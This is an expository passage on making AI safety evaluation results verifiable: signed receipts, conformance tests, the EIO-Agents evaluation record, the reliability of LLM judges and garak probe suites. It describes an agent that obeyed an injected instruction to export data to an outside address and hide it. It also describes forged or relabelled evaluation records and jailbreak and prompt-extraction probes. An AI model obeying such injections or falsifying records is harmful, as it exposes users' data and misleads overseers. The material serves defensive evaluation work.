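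For example, suppose the publisher of an evaluation digest made 40 attempts at probe p2, excluded 20 of them from the score, and reported this in a new field called "excluded". The remaining 20 include three failures, so the pass rate is 0.85. A verifier that skipped the unfamiliar field would confirm 0.85, and its user would not learn that half the attempts had been excluded. A verifier for a closed format would reject the record because it contains an unfamiliar field.

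Adding a field to the format requires a new version, and existing verifiers reject the new records until someone updates the software. Old fields are also hard to remove. Chueayen keeps "cost_prevented_eur" only for compatibility with existing issuers, advises new issuers to write 0, and forbids verifiers from treating any other value as proof of savings.

In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, another individual draft, Tsyrulnikov (2026) makes the same choice for models that run inside secure hardware. Verifiers must reject unknown fields, and the first version covers only two hardware platforms. Even on a machine with a secure graphics processor, where much of a large model's computation would take place, the receipt covers only the main processor. Covering the graphics processor requires a future version of the format.

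A JEP event can include extensions in an object called "ext" and name the critical ones in a list called "ext_crit". A verifier that does not recognize a critical extension must fail the extension check, but it may ignore an unknown extension that is not on the list. The publisher in the example could list "excluded" as critical and leave a contact address off the list.

This arrangement relies on the publisher to mark the right fields. A publisher who wanted to hide the excluded attempts could leave "excluded" off the critical list. Wang requires each extension's definition to state whether the extension may be critical, but not whether it must be.

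*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), an individual draft for recording decisions about the actions of AI agents, allows new optional fields without a new version number. But the signature covers exactly five named top-level fields, and changing that set requires a new version. Any other top-level field is therefore unsigned, and anyone who handles the receipt can change it without invalidating the signature.

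The supporting evidence for a Vaara receipt is in a separate record, and the signed part contains only its hash. If a verifier reads the evidence without recomputing the hash, an agent could relabel an irreversible action as a permitted one and the signature would still be valid. Sirkkavaara's test vectors include this attack.

A sensible compromise for evaluation digests would be to fix the set of fields that can affect a count, score or verdict, and allow extensions for everything else. The specification, not the publisher, would then decide which additions a verifier may ignore.

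### AID-1: 69 vectors and a separately versioned corpus

*AID-1* (Watts, 2026) is an architecture for recording who or what an AI system is, who authorized it to act, and what it did. It separates these questions, so a valid signature does not by itself establish identity or authority.

The conformance draft describes a corpus of 69 vectors. A vector typically combines a base record with one specified change. For example, the test program might replace the public key in a correctly signed record, and the verifier would have to reject the result. The test program must change nothing beyond what is specified, which makes a failure easier to trace. Other vectors cover reused requests, revoked permissions, and logs with deleted or reordered entries.

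Each test vector has an expected outcome of ALLOW, DENY or INDETERMINATE, sometimes with a failure code. A tester must not count INDETERMINATE as ALLOW, and the implementation under test must not receive the expected outcomes. The same corpus has to work for software that stores its keys in ordinary files and for software that uses secure hardware.

One mandatory case, R5, tests whether a system treats authenticity as proof of quality. AID-1 verification must succeed, but a later check for scientific admissibility must reject the same evidence. A system that automatically accepts verified evidence fails the test. A corpus for evaluation digests could include a similar case, with an authentic, correctly scored record from a probe suite too weak to support a safety decision. The verifier should accept the record, but the software that makes the safety decision should still be able to reject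 it.

Watts recommends versioning the corpus separately from the specification, so that maintainers can add a vector for a newly discovered bug without changing the rules. The corpus should state which revision of AID-1 it tests. A conformance report should name the revisions of both the corpus and the implementation.

Watts also warns that "a weak oracle can certify incorrect behavior", where the oracle is the source of the expected answers, and recommends protecting the corpus with hashes or a similar method. The draft gives a directory layout and the rules for running the 69 vectors, but it doesn't include or link to the vectors, so a reader cannot judge from it how strong the oracle is.

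### JEP: separate duties for producers and verifiers

The JEP draft assigns separate duties to the software that creates events and the software that checks them. A producer must give each event a stable identifier, never reuse that identifier for different content, write the event in canonical form and sign it. A verifier must reject duplicate fields, check the signature, compute the event's hash and report the result of each check. Software that acts on events, such as a system that grants a permission, must also never apply the same event twice.

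An auditor who only reads records can claim conformance as a verifier without writing any signing code. Verifiers and producers also need different tests. A test vector for a verifier is a finished record paired with the correct verdict. To test a producer of evaluation digests, a corpus would have to supply fixed model outputs and the correct record to compare with the producer's.

A JEP verifier gives each check one of six results: pass, fail, not checked, not applicable, unsupported or indeterminate. "Unsupported" means the software lacks the check, and "indeterminate" means it has the check but not enough evidence to complete it. Wang forbids a verifier to report a check as passed without performing it. Under these rules, a verifier for evaluation digests could confirm a signature even when it cannot re-derive the scores.

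JEP also shows how a specification and its tests can stop matching. Wang wrote the conformance draft for version 0.6, which required every event to include a single-use value called a nonce. Version 0.7 dropped that requirement and made an "id" field mandatory. An event that is valid under 0.6 can therefore be invalid under 0.7, but records in both versions have "1" in their version field. Wang forbids a verifier from trying the new rules and then silently falling back on the old ones, so the verifier's user needs another way to know which rules apply.

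Wang published version 0.7 in September 2026, and a companion draft, *JEP Profiles and Interoperability* (2026), was updated the same day. The conformance draft was not updated, and it expired in November. Wang expects a matching revision, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The old conformance draft also recommends versioning the tests separately, as 0.6.1, 0.6.2 and so on. Its sample report lists 142 tests passed and none failed, and gives the versions of the software and of JEP. But it omits the test version, so a reader could not tell which 142 tests passed.

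### Reason codes

Faulty software can pass a test that requires only a rejection, because it may reject the input for the wrong reason. This is why the earlier rounding vector needed a fresh hash. Similarly, if a test receipt is not signed again after an unknown field is added, a verifier that does not check for unknown fields would still reject it because the old signature no longer matches.

Reason codes can expose this fault. A reason code is a fixed label for the cause of a rejection, such as JEP's ERR_SIGNATURE_INVALID. If the vector required the code for an unknown field, the faulty verifier would return the wrong code and fail. Chueayen's draft has no such codes and requires only that verifiers reject every invalid vector. In June 2026 the published set had six valid and eight invalid vectors, although the current draft gives at least a dozen grounds for rejection.

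*MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) tested whether verifiers return the correct reason for a verdict as well as the correct verdict. MutMem produces evidence about the long-term memory of AI agents, including which memories an agent retrieved and who authorized a change to one. Saidi wrote one verifier in JavaScript and another in Python, with no shared verifier code, and ran both on 72 test vectors. Both returned the correct verdict and primary reason every time. The protocol defines 37 reasons for rejecting evidence of a retrieval, and returning a reason outside the list is a verifier error.

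MutMem also makes some omissions easy to detect. The evidence for a retrieval that returned *r* memories must contain exactly 13 + 5*r* objects, so three memories require 28. If an object is missing, the verifier can reject the evidence before it checks any signature. A verifier could check an evaluation digest by counting its records in the same way. Three probes with 20 attempts each require 60 recorded outputs, so a file with 59 is incomplete.

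Giving an exact reason for rejecting a record requires a fixed order of checks, because a record can have several faults at once. In *Who Assures the Verifier?*, Sokolov (2026) studied this for the European Digital Identity Wallet, which lets people prove facts about themselves to businesses and public services. Officials certify the wallets, but Sokolov asked what evidence shows that a business's software checks the wallet's data properly.

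Sokolov wrote 17 refusal rules and put them in order. The first rule that applies gives the official reason. If a business's registration is suspended and the signature on the person's data is also invalid, the correct code is the one for the suspension. The corpus has 36 invented transactions, six valid and 30 invalid. Sokolov wrote three programs, in Python, JavaScript and the data-processing language jq, and ran each on every transaction. All 108 runs gave the expected verdict and reason.

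The result does not show that any real product conforms. The test inputs include facts such as whether a signature is valid, so the programs never check a signature or parse a real wallet message. Three of the 17 rules are Sokolov's research proposals and are not part of the adopted wallet requirements.

Sokolov notes that detailed codes can also reveal how a system works and are hard to change once other software depends on them. A specification could publish broad codes and restrict the finer detail to authorized reviewers. Detailed codes would reveal less about an open verifier for public evaluation digests, since anyone can already read its source code.

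### When one author writes the rules, the vectors and the programs

Saidi and Sokolov each wrote the rules, the test vectors, and all the programs used in their own tests. Aqta published the receipt specification, the program that issues receipts, and both reference verifiers. Its compatibility test creates a receipt with Aqta's Python issuer and checks it with Aqta's TypeScript verifier.

Agreement under these conditions still shows that one person's reading of the rules gives the same result in different programming languages, at least for the cases in the corpus. Comparing the results can catch the differences in number formatting and sorting that often break hashes.

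It provides little evidence that a stranger could write a correct verifier from the text, because an author knows what an ambiguous sentence was meant to say. If one person had written both programs in the earlier four-decimal example, both would have rounded, and nothing would have revealed the gap in the rule.

Agreement also cannot show that the rules are right. Sokolov acknowledges that the test generator, the expected answers and all three programs could share one conceptual mistake. More programs by the same author would not help much, so the 108 runs are better counted as 36 test cases than as 108 separate pieces of evidence. Sokolov also discloses using AI to help with coding. If one model helped with all three programs, the same misinterpretation of a rule could appear in each of them.

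Saidi also states that no outside team has reproduced the MutMem system or its experiments. Sirkkavaara reports that independent implementers already recompute Vaara receipts from the public vectors, but does not name them. Even if they were named, it would matter whether they wrote their own software from the specification or ran the checker supplied with the vectors.

### Outside test events and mutation testing

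Sokolov proposes two next steps. The first is a plugfest, run by someone else, at which developers test their products against one another. At least three independent products would run the same signed corpus. A disagreement could come from a bug, an ambiguous rule or a wrong test vector, and people who had read the specification separately would have to work out which. The second is to report separately in the results what a product can check, what it is configured to check, and whether the code is in use in the live service.

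Such an event for evaluation digests could also test producers. Each team would score the same recorded outputs and write a digest, and every other team's verifier would check it. If four teams each brought a producer and a verifier, there would be 16 pairings, 12 of them between different teams.

The second step is mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately puts faults into a working verifier, one at a time, and checks whether the corpus catches them. Frost's cryptographic study changed expected answers to test the harness, whereas mutation testing changes the verifier to test the corpus. Take the two vectors from the first example, a record with a share of 0.6667 that a verifier must accept and one with 0.6666 that it must reject, both with correct hashes. Four possible faults would have these effects:

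| Fault put into the verifier | Record with 0.6667 | Record with 0.6666 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts decimals off instead of rounding | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
| Does not compare the share at all | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Rounds ties the wrong way | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| Does not check the hash | Accepts | Rejects | No |

The corpus catches only two of the four faulty verifiers. To catch the other two, it needs a record with a rounding tie and a record with a wrong hash. Reason codes make mutation testing more sensitive because they can expose a faulty verifier that rejects the right records but reports the wrong reason.

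Mutation testing needs no outside developers, so whoever writes a small specification can start with it. But it only removes or changes checks that the verifier already has. If the writer never considered that a publisher might exclude attempts from the score, the specification will have no rule about it and the verifier will have no check to remove. The tests could then catch every deliberate fault and still miss the gap. If a developer from another organization tried to produce a digest from a run in which five attempts had timed out, they would have to ask how to handle those attempts.

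## EIO-Agents: an evaluation record whose verdict can be recomputed

EIO-Agents, the October 2026 prototype Bousetouane used to detect an altered verdict, can hold the result of a safety evaluation, which none of the receipt formats can. It is the closest thing so far to a full evaluation digest. It covers AI agents, systems in which a language model calls tools and acts over many turns. The Evaluation Intelligence Ontology (EIO) defines how evidence leads to a verdict of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. The Portable Evaluation Record (PER) is a JSON file containing the result of one evaluation under those rules.

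Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company that maintains EIO-Agents and built the testing system used for its main examples. In the paper, Bousetouane calls EIO-Agents a standard, meaning an open specification that others are invited to adopt. No standards body has recognized it, and the current release has the status "candidate".

### From evidence to a decision

An EIO verdict comes at the end of a chain with five links:

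1. Evidence is something on record from the evaluation, such as a passage in the agent's answer, a receipt for a tool call, or a change in the state of a system.
2. A predicate is a defined behavior to check for. One of them, untrusted-instruction-execution, covers an agent that acts on an instruction it should not have trusted.
3. A claim states that a predicate passed or failed at particular turns of the conversation, and cites the evidence.
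4. Proof is a status, PROVEN or UNPROVEN, that software computes for each claim.
5. The decision is the verdict that follows from the claims.

The release defines 58 predicates, of which 49 describe risks, seven describe safeguards that should be present, and two are observations that never count as violations. Each has an evidence contract, a list of what a claim must cite. A claim of untrusted-instruction-execution must cite both something the agent did and the untrusted text, which counts only as context. Without such definitions, two tools can report "hallucination" based on different tests. One might check that every cited figure appears in the source documents, while the other asks a model whether the answer sounds made up.

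The definitions are in 41 files, called modules. Every PER lists the SHA-256 hash of each module, so a reader can tell exactly which wording of a predicate the evaluator used.

Besides pass and fail, a claim can have five other states, for cases such as a predicate that did not apply, a question nobody resolved, or an evaluator error. None of these states counts as a pass. The record must also list each required check the evaluation did not complete and the cause, so that readers cannot mistake an untested behavior for one that passed.

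### Which evidence can show what an agent did

A malicious message from a user shows that somebody attempted an attack, but not that the agent went along with it. Bousetouane turns this distinction into a formula, the witness rule, that software can apply to any piece of evidence *r*:

witness(*r*) = [κ(*r*) ∈ *K*⁺] ∧ [σ(*r*) ∈ *S*⁺] ∧ [σ(*r*) ∈ Γ(κ(*r*))] ∧ paired(*r*)

The symbol ∈ means "is one of" and ∧ means "and", so all four conditions must hold.

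- κ(*r*) is the type of evidence, and *K*⁺ is the set of types that can prove behavior. Seven of the 11 types qualify, including tool receipts and passages from the agent's answers. User messages and retrieved documents do not.
- σ(*r*) is the source of the evidence, and *S*⁺ is the set of sources that may witness. Five of the ten qualify, among them the agent's own tool calls and human review.
- Γ(κ(*r*)) is the set of sources that fit the type. This condition excludes mismatches, such as a tool receipt that supposedly came from a policy document.
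- paired(*r*) concerns the output that a tool returns. It counts only if the claim also cites the agent's call to that tool.

Eleven types and ten sources make 110 pairs. Of these, 11 can witness the agent's behavior on their own, and 3 more can do so only with the paired tool call. Another 13 are compatible but never witness it, and the remaining 83 are mismatches. One of the 13 is a passage that a model judge attributes to the agent but appears in no source.

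### When a claim counts as proven

Evidence also needs an anchor, meaning a precise location. An exact passage or a tool receipt is precise enough, but a reference to a whole turn only tells the reader where to look. The proof rule for a claim *c* is then:

proven(*c*) ⇔ *d*(*c*) ∈ {deterministic, human} ∧ [∃*r* ∈ *E*(*c*): wa(*r*)] ∧ [φ(*c*) = exact ∨ β(*c*) = CONFIRMED]

Here ⇔ means "exactly when", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∨ means "or".

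- *d*(*c*) is the decider: ordinary code ("deterministic"), a person, or a language model. Only the first two can prove a claim.
- *E*(*c*) is the evidence that the claim cites, and wa(*r*) is true if *r* is both a witness and precisely anchored.
- φ(*c*) describes how closely the check matches the predicate. It is "exact" if the check covers the whole behavior. Otherwise the check is a proxy, which covers something narrower.
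- β(*c*) describes what happened in re-tests. CONFIRMED means that the behavior recurred in every one.

A proxy check can therefore prove a claim only if the behavior recurs in every re-test, so an intermittent breach becomes less likely to count as proven as the evaluator runs more re-tests. If an agent repeats a breach 80% of the time, the breach has an 80% chance of reaching CONFIRMED after one re-test, about 33% after five and 11% after ten. A specification for evaluation digests should fix the number of re-tests in advance or set a threshold for the recurrence rate.

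The verdict depends on what Bousetouane calls decisive conditions, such as a score below its minimum or a policy rule that a finding has triggered. A condition has the effect BLOCK if it rests on a proven failure or on a use of the agent that the deployer has declared prohibited. Otherwise its effect is REVIEW, which means a person must decide before release. The verdict is the most severe of these effects, or PASS if there are no decisive conditions.

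PROVEN means only that a claim satisfied these rules. The code that decided it may have a bug, and the archive may be wrong.

### One evaluation, from 243 claims to BLOCK

The paper's main example, FIN_3, is a 40-turn test of an agent that assesses credit applications. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes the kind of system that ran it. Software puts the agent through a hostile conversation and records every turn. Several model judges, called jurors, then score the finished conversation from different perspectives and vote again if they disagree.

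FIN_3 produced 243 claims under 29 predicates. Code decided 59 of them and the jury decided 184. Of the 243 claims, 93 passed, 14 failed and 87 did not apply. The other 49 were jury decisions without admissible evidence. For 43 of those, nearly a quarter of all the jury's decisions, the only support was a quotation that appeared in none of the turn's sources.

Only one of the record's 12 findings is PROVEN. At turn 5, the user's message contained a forwarded "system notice" that told the agent to send an export to an outside email address and then remove the address from its notes. The agent called the tool, replied that it had processed the export "as instructed", and said it would remove the address. The claim cites the tool call as the witness, the reply as the location and the user's message as context. The verdict came from a code check that was only a proxy, but the behavior recurred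 in all five re-tests.

The agent's overall readiness score was 65.3, a weighted average of four component scores, but the breach capped it at 49, below the required minimum of 85. The three decisive conditions were the breach, the low score, and a rule triggered by high-severity findings. If the breach had been unproven, all three would have led only to REVIEW, so the verdict depended on one of the 243 claims.

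This happens in the paper's second example. An exam-grading agent also carried out an injected instruction, with a tool call as evidence and the same cap on its score. But the behavior did not recur in any of the five re-tests, so the verdict on the claim was UNPROVEN.

| Record | Agent | Claims | Findings | From the jury | Proven | Readiness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIN_3 | Credit underwriting | 243 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 49 | BLOCK |
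| EXAM_B | Exam grading | 132 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 49 | REVIEW |
| MED_1 | Healthcare operations | 243 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 68 | REVIEW |

An outsider could not repeat the re-tests in the same way, because they used a version of the testing system that ProofAgent.ai has not released. Some scores are also hard to check by hand. FIN_3 scores 96.1 for resistance to hallucination, but two of its 16 applicable claims failed, which would give a plain pass rate of 87.5%. Producers currently use their own scoring formulas, and Bousetouane plans to add a common one.

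### What the verifier recomputes

A PER has 14 top-level blocks and allows no others. The evidence, claims and coverage blocks hold the facts. Every result, including the findings, scores and verdict, must follow from the claims. The record's hash is the SHA-256 of its canonical form under JCS.

Bousetouane's library offers two levels of checking. The "validate" command needs only the record, from which it recomputes which evidence can witness, whether each claim satisfies its evidence contract, which findings are proven, and what the verdict should be. The "verify" command also needs the evaluation bundle, which holds the conversation, tool calls, claims and jury votes. It rebuilds the whole record from the bundle and compares the hashes.

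Bousetouane's altered record was a copy of FIN_3 with only the verdict changed. It failed three checks:

- The format check found a PASS in a record that still listed conditions for BLOCK.
- The verifier recomputed the verdict from those conditions and got BLOCK.
- The verifier rebuilt the record from the bundle and got different bytes.

A more careful forger would change the failed claim to a pass and then recalculate the scores, findings, verdict and hash to match. The claim's identifier would stay the same, because it does not depend on whether the claim passed. This record could get through the first two checks, and only comparing it with the bundle would expose the forgery. Outsiders cannot make that comparison if the publisher releases the record without the bundle.

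Even with the bundle, an outsider can re-derive the verdict only from claims already marked pass or fail, because none of the checks that Bousetouane lists redoes that marking. In the three-probe example, this would be like recomputing the share of two thirds from the three probe results without rescoring the 60 outputs. Where code did the scoring, an evaluation digest should go further and name the exact scoring program, so that an outsider can run it on the outputs. Neither approach would show that the run took place.

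### The tests supplied with EIO-Agents

The project includes a small conformance corpus. Its reference records give the exact output required for stored bundles, and Bousetouane reports that different versions of Python produce them with identical bytes. A self-test also puts 31 faults into a valid record, one at a time, and requires the verifier to catch each one. One fault marks a user's message as a witness, and another lowers the verdict from BLOCK to REVIEW. Another 40 invalid inputs test the 37 automatic checks on the specification's own files, so they are of little use to someone writing a new verifier.

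No second implementation exists yet, so the rules, tests and software share one origin, as they did in Saidi's and Sokolov's studies. The hashed data includes a header naming the program that produced the record. If another team's program put its own name there, it would get a different hash from the same evidence, even if it followed every rule. Bousetouane states that re-deriving a record requires the same version of the library. A specification meant for several verifiers should leave the program's name out of the hashed data or require verifiers to copy the original name.

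The only example from a different producer is a bundle that Bousetouane wrote by hand for a fictional company. It converts to a record with a matching hash, but the record will not fully satisfy the format until a later release replaces identifiers tied to the first producer.

### A recorded judgment and a fresh one

Anyone with the bundle can recount the jury's votes in FIN_3 and get the same totals, but asking the jurors again is a rerun, and some of their answers may change.

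In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four model judges assessed the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. The flip rate, or how often a verdict changed between runs, ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the judges. For the main judge, it was about 40% on items whose verdict changed at least once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar figures for two older models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut one judge's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but the other's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

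The likely cause is floating-point differences between runs, which can arise when a server processes many users' requests together. Ayyagari did not test this explanation, and used only one cloud platform.

Averages vary less between runs than single verdicts do. In Ayyagari's study, for example, the main judge picked the same top models in all ten runs. But an EIO finding can depend on a single claim. If each of the 184 jury decisions in FIN_3 had a 5% chance of changing, a fresh jury would change about nine of them. The new record would probably have different findings and would certainly have a different hash.

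EIO records the model and random seed behind each model-decided claim, so an outsider knows what to rerun if the model is still available. Once the model is gone, anyone checking the claim can check only the stored judgments. One judge that Ayyagari had planned to include disappeared from the platform during the study.

### Why a unanimous jury is not proof

Bousetouane excludes model judgments from proof because of the kind of evidence they are, and the exclusion would apply even to a perfectly consistent judge. Agreement among jurors can raise confidence in an interpretation, but it cannot supply a tool call that is missing from the record. None of the jury's 47 findings across the three example records is PROVEN.

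Other studies give practical reasons to distrust unanimity. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model to give answers to school mathematics problems that it would itself approve. The share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges from three model families, and all three judges accepted 55% of them. A mistake that looks plausible to one judge tends to look plausible to the others, so adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

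For a safety question in finance or medicine, the evaluator's choice of judges may also decide the result. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess about 350 questions to a chatbot and its answers. Most of the questions concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Llama 3.3 rated 81% of these questions safe, while Gemma 3 rated 13% safe. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that such advice was unsuitable for a language model. The judges agreed more on violence and other overt harm.

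The proof rule does accept a person's decision about the same evidence. People also make mistakes, and Bousetouane does not compare the accuracy of human reviewers with that of juries. The advantage of a human decision under EIO is that an identified person is accountable for it.

### Harms that only judgment can find

The healthcare example shows a drawback of the rule. All 68 claims that code decided in MED_1 passed. The jury found 30 problems, and 17 of the record's 34 findings were of high severity or worse, but the verdict could still be no stronger than REVIEW. Bousetouane accepts this as a deliberate trade-off and notes that only judgment can reveal some harms, such as an invented clinical fact. A deployer who wants such failures to stop a release can require a human decision, which can count as proof.

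The drawback would be greater for evaluation digests of ordinary chatbots, where nearly all the harm is in the text. For the question about a drug dose, the recorded answer can show exactly what the model wrote, but not whether the dose is dangerous. Code could decide this with a table of maximum doses, but most safety questions have no such table. A person could read all 60 outputs of a small evaluation, but in one with 100,000 outputs, almost every serious failure would end in REVIEW.

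Evaluations cannot realistically leave out model judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored answers to harmful requests with both model judges and a simple rule that searched for set phrases. The rule labeled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. In a sample of 250 answers, two model judges from different companies found 21 and 19 unsafe, or about 8%. On another 185 answers, a human reviewer who had not seen the main judge's labels agreed with it closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). An evaluation digest based on the phrase rule would have been badly wrong even though it could be fully re-derived.

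The judge did well here at deciding whether an answer gives useful help with a harmful request, which is a fairly clear question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for financial advice suggest that the same method would be less reliable on subtler harms. A specification should therefore allow model judgments but keep them separate, as EIO does, so that readers can see how much of the verdict depends on them.

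### Commit-first judging and the judge's own mistakes

Commit-first judging makes a model judge harder to fool by having it solve the task itself and commit to an answer before it uses the candidate's. The judge accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit first, it accepted 1.2%.

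Zhou also derives a limit. Suppose the judge's answer is independent of the candidate's. It then accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is for problems that the candidate got wrong. In Zhou's test the limit was about 7%. The method therefore works only as well as the judge can do the task.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied what happens when the judge cannot do the task itself. The paper first examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant settings used commit-first judging. Nine told the judge to reason step by step with the candidate in view, and all nine contained the same typing error, which showed that they descended from one prompt.

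The experiment used four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, 96 in all. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best programs seeded the next round. Hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as diverged if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. He ran each main condition twice on the two tasks where programs diverged.

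| Task | Ordinary judging, diverged of 96 | Commit-first judging, diverged of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). The winning program also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described its effect, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging removed the problem because the judge's own solution was correct.

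On the duration task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly formed inputs and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. In one of the two runs, the programs also ended at 0.667, although the evaluation score was 0.99. A fixed answer makes the comparison more repeatable, but here it carried the judge's mistake into the score. An outsider who recomputed the score from the stored judgments would still get 0.99.

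Re-derivation is still useful when the scoring rule is wrong, because someone with the outputs can apply a better one. Gozel ran the hidden tests again on all 1,642 stored programs and reproduced every recorded pass rate. Gozel had also found two hidden tests that the task descriptions did not justify. Removing them lowers average correctness in the first interval run under ordinary judging from 0.68 to 0.52, a result that did not require running a model.

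Gozel suggests testing the judge first by scoring its own solutions to the tasks. This cost pennies, and neither judge tested solved the duration task in three attempts. But Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and commit-first judging worked there in both runs. On another attempt the judge might have committed to a wrong answer, so three attempts are too few to rely on. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, and under ordinary judging only 4 of its 96 programs diverged, which made it a better judge for this task than the more capable Opus 4.8.

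The study is small, all its judges came from one company, and two of its four tasks were so easy that no gap could appear. Gozel is also founding a business that assesses automated evaluators. Commit-first judging only works for tasks with a definite answer. It could help judge an answer about a maximum drug dose, but there are many acceptable ways to refuse a dangerous request, so a judge cannot commit to one in advance. For most safety probes, the more useful idea is to publish the judge's results on examples with known answers alongside its judgments.

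### The Evaluation Context Protocol

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, from August 2026, proposes that evaluators declare which human-labeled examples they used to check a model judge, how well the judge agreed with the human labels, and when they last checked it. The software would reject any judge whose record was missing, too weak or out of date.

ECP standardizes the connection between the testing software and the agent, which is an earlier stage than the one EIO standardizes. The software has three commands to start the agent, advance it by one step, and reset it. After each step, the agent returns its visible answer, a list of the tools it called, and an explanation written for evaluators. The software can then match text, check the tool calls, or use a model as a judge. The test fails if any required check fails, so an agent that reaches the right answer with a forbidden tool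 does not pass.

The August version records the name and arguments of each tool call but not what the tool returned. Under EIO's witness rule, an ECP result could support a claim that the agent called a tool, but not a claim about the call's effect.

The larger difference from ECP is that an outsider with the EIO-Agents bundle can detect a record changed after the test. EIO-Agents has no signatures yet, and ECP's reports were still unsigned in August. ECP's planned hashes would cover the test definition, the agent version and the model names.

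The Evaluation Context Protocol's *ECP Python SDK* reached version 0.10.0 in October 2026 and uses version 1.0 of the protocol. Its download page lists signatures for the software package but none for evaluation reports. The SDK includes a tool for testing adapters, the code that converts another framework's output into ECP's format. A developer saves a raw response with its correct conversion and replays it after each update. If the replay produces an empty list of tool calls where there should be some, the developer knows the adapter has broken and doesn't blame the agent.

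ECP also has a command that checks whether an implementation answers the protocol's commands correctly. By its own standard, ECP can be called vendor-neutral only if at least two independent implementations pass the same conformance suite. In August it had not met that condition, and its authors had not yet tested whether it catches more faults than checking final answers alone.

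## garak: what happens to results when a public probe suite grows

The records described so far each cover one evaluation with a fixed set of tests. Public probe suites keep changing, and a new version can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. One example is NVIDIA's scanner garak, the source of the two profanity results for GPT-2, which has more than 190 probes as of version 0.18.0.

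### From a prompt to a report

Each probe sends the model prompts designed to make it fail. Some try to get around the model's safety training (jailbreaks) or hide instructions in text the model has to process (prompt injection). Others check for leaked training data, harmful content, false statements, or output that could attack another program. Some probes use a fixed list of prompts, while others adapt to the model's replies. By default, garak collects five outputs for each prompt.

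Detectors then score each output between 0 and 1. Most look for keywords or use a classifier, according to garak's *FAQ*. A threshold in garak's settings determines which scores count as hits, or successful attacks. The pass rate is the share of scored outputs that are not hits. Each probe has a main detector, and users can turn on extra ones, so two people running the same probe may get different sets of results.

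The main report is a JSONL file, which has one JSON object per line. garak's *Reporting* describes its entries:

- An attempt entry has status 0 before garak sends the prompt, 1 when there is a response, and 2 when there is also a score.
- An eval entry gives the results for one probe and one detector. Outputs that the detector could not score have their own count and do not affect the pass rate.
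- A digest entry summarizes the run, including the number of outputs evaluated and passed for each detector.

The "digest" in garak is a summary inside the report. The documentation describes no hash or signature for it, so it is not an evaluation digest in the sense used here. The full report is more useful for re-deriving results because it contains every prompt, response and score.

A pass rate can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. garak therefore also estimates hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a prompt has *n* scored outputs, of which *c* are hits, then

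hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* outputs picked at random contain no hit. One hit in five outputs gives 20% for *k* = 1, 40% for *k* = 2 and 100% for *k* = 5. garak averages these figures over the prompts and always includes the one for the full number of outputs. A run with ten outputs per prompt therefore reports hit@10, which will usually be higher than the hit@5 from a run with five, even for the same model.

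### New versions in 2026

Cankurt's *Garak* reports that version 0.14.0, released in February, redesigned the HTML report and that version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates. These changes affect how garak presents results, not whether an output passes.

Version 0.15.0, released in May, added a probe that attacks over several turns of conversation, one that tries to extract the developer's hidden instructions, and one that attacks an AI agent through its tools. It also added a refusal detector based on the language model ModernBERT. Version 0.16.0 followed in August. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* records that version 0.17.0, released in September, added tags for grouping results by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. Regrouping results can change a category's average even when no individual result changes.

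By default, garak runs every active probe, so a user who upgrades may run new tests without having chosen them. But garak's *agent breaker* lists the probe for agents as inactive, so it runs only if the user selects it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the version number alone which probes ran. NVIDIA's packaged version of the scanner instead passes garak an explicit list of probes, along with settings such as the temperature.

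A probe can also change while keeping its name. Suppose the developers found past-tense prompts in garak's FutureTense probe and corrected them. The probe would improve, but results from before and after the correction would come from different tests.

The report format can also change between versions. garak's *analyze* warns that the analysis tools are meant for reports from the same version of garak, and that a minor release may be unable to read older files. Anyone who archives a report should therefore also archive the version of garak that produced it.

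Martin (2026) updated the published scan results for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Martin changed the model under test, moved to garak 0.14.0, and summarized each family of probes by its lower quartile instead of its mean. A reader comparing the new results with the old ones therefore cannot tell how much of any difference comes from the model.

### What the documentation says about comparing scores

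According to garak's FAQ, its results do not have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a probe is better, but the scores have no common scale, so comparing pass rates across probes is meaningless.

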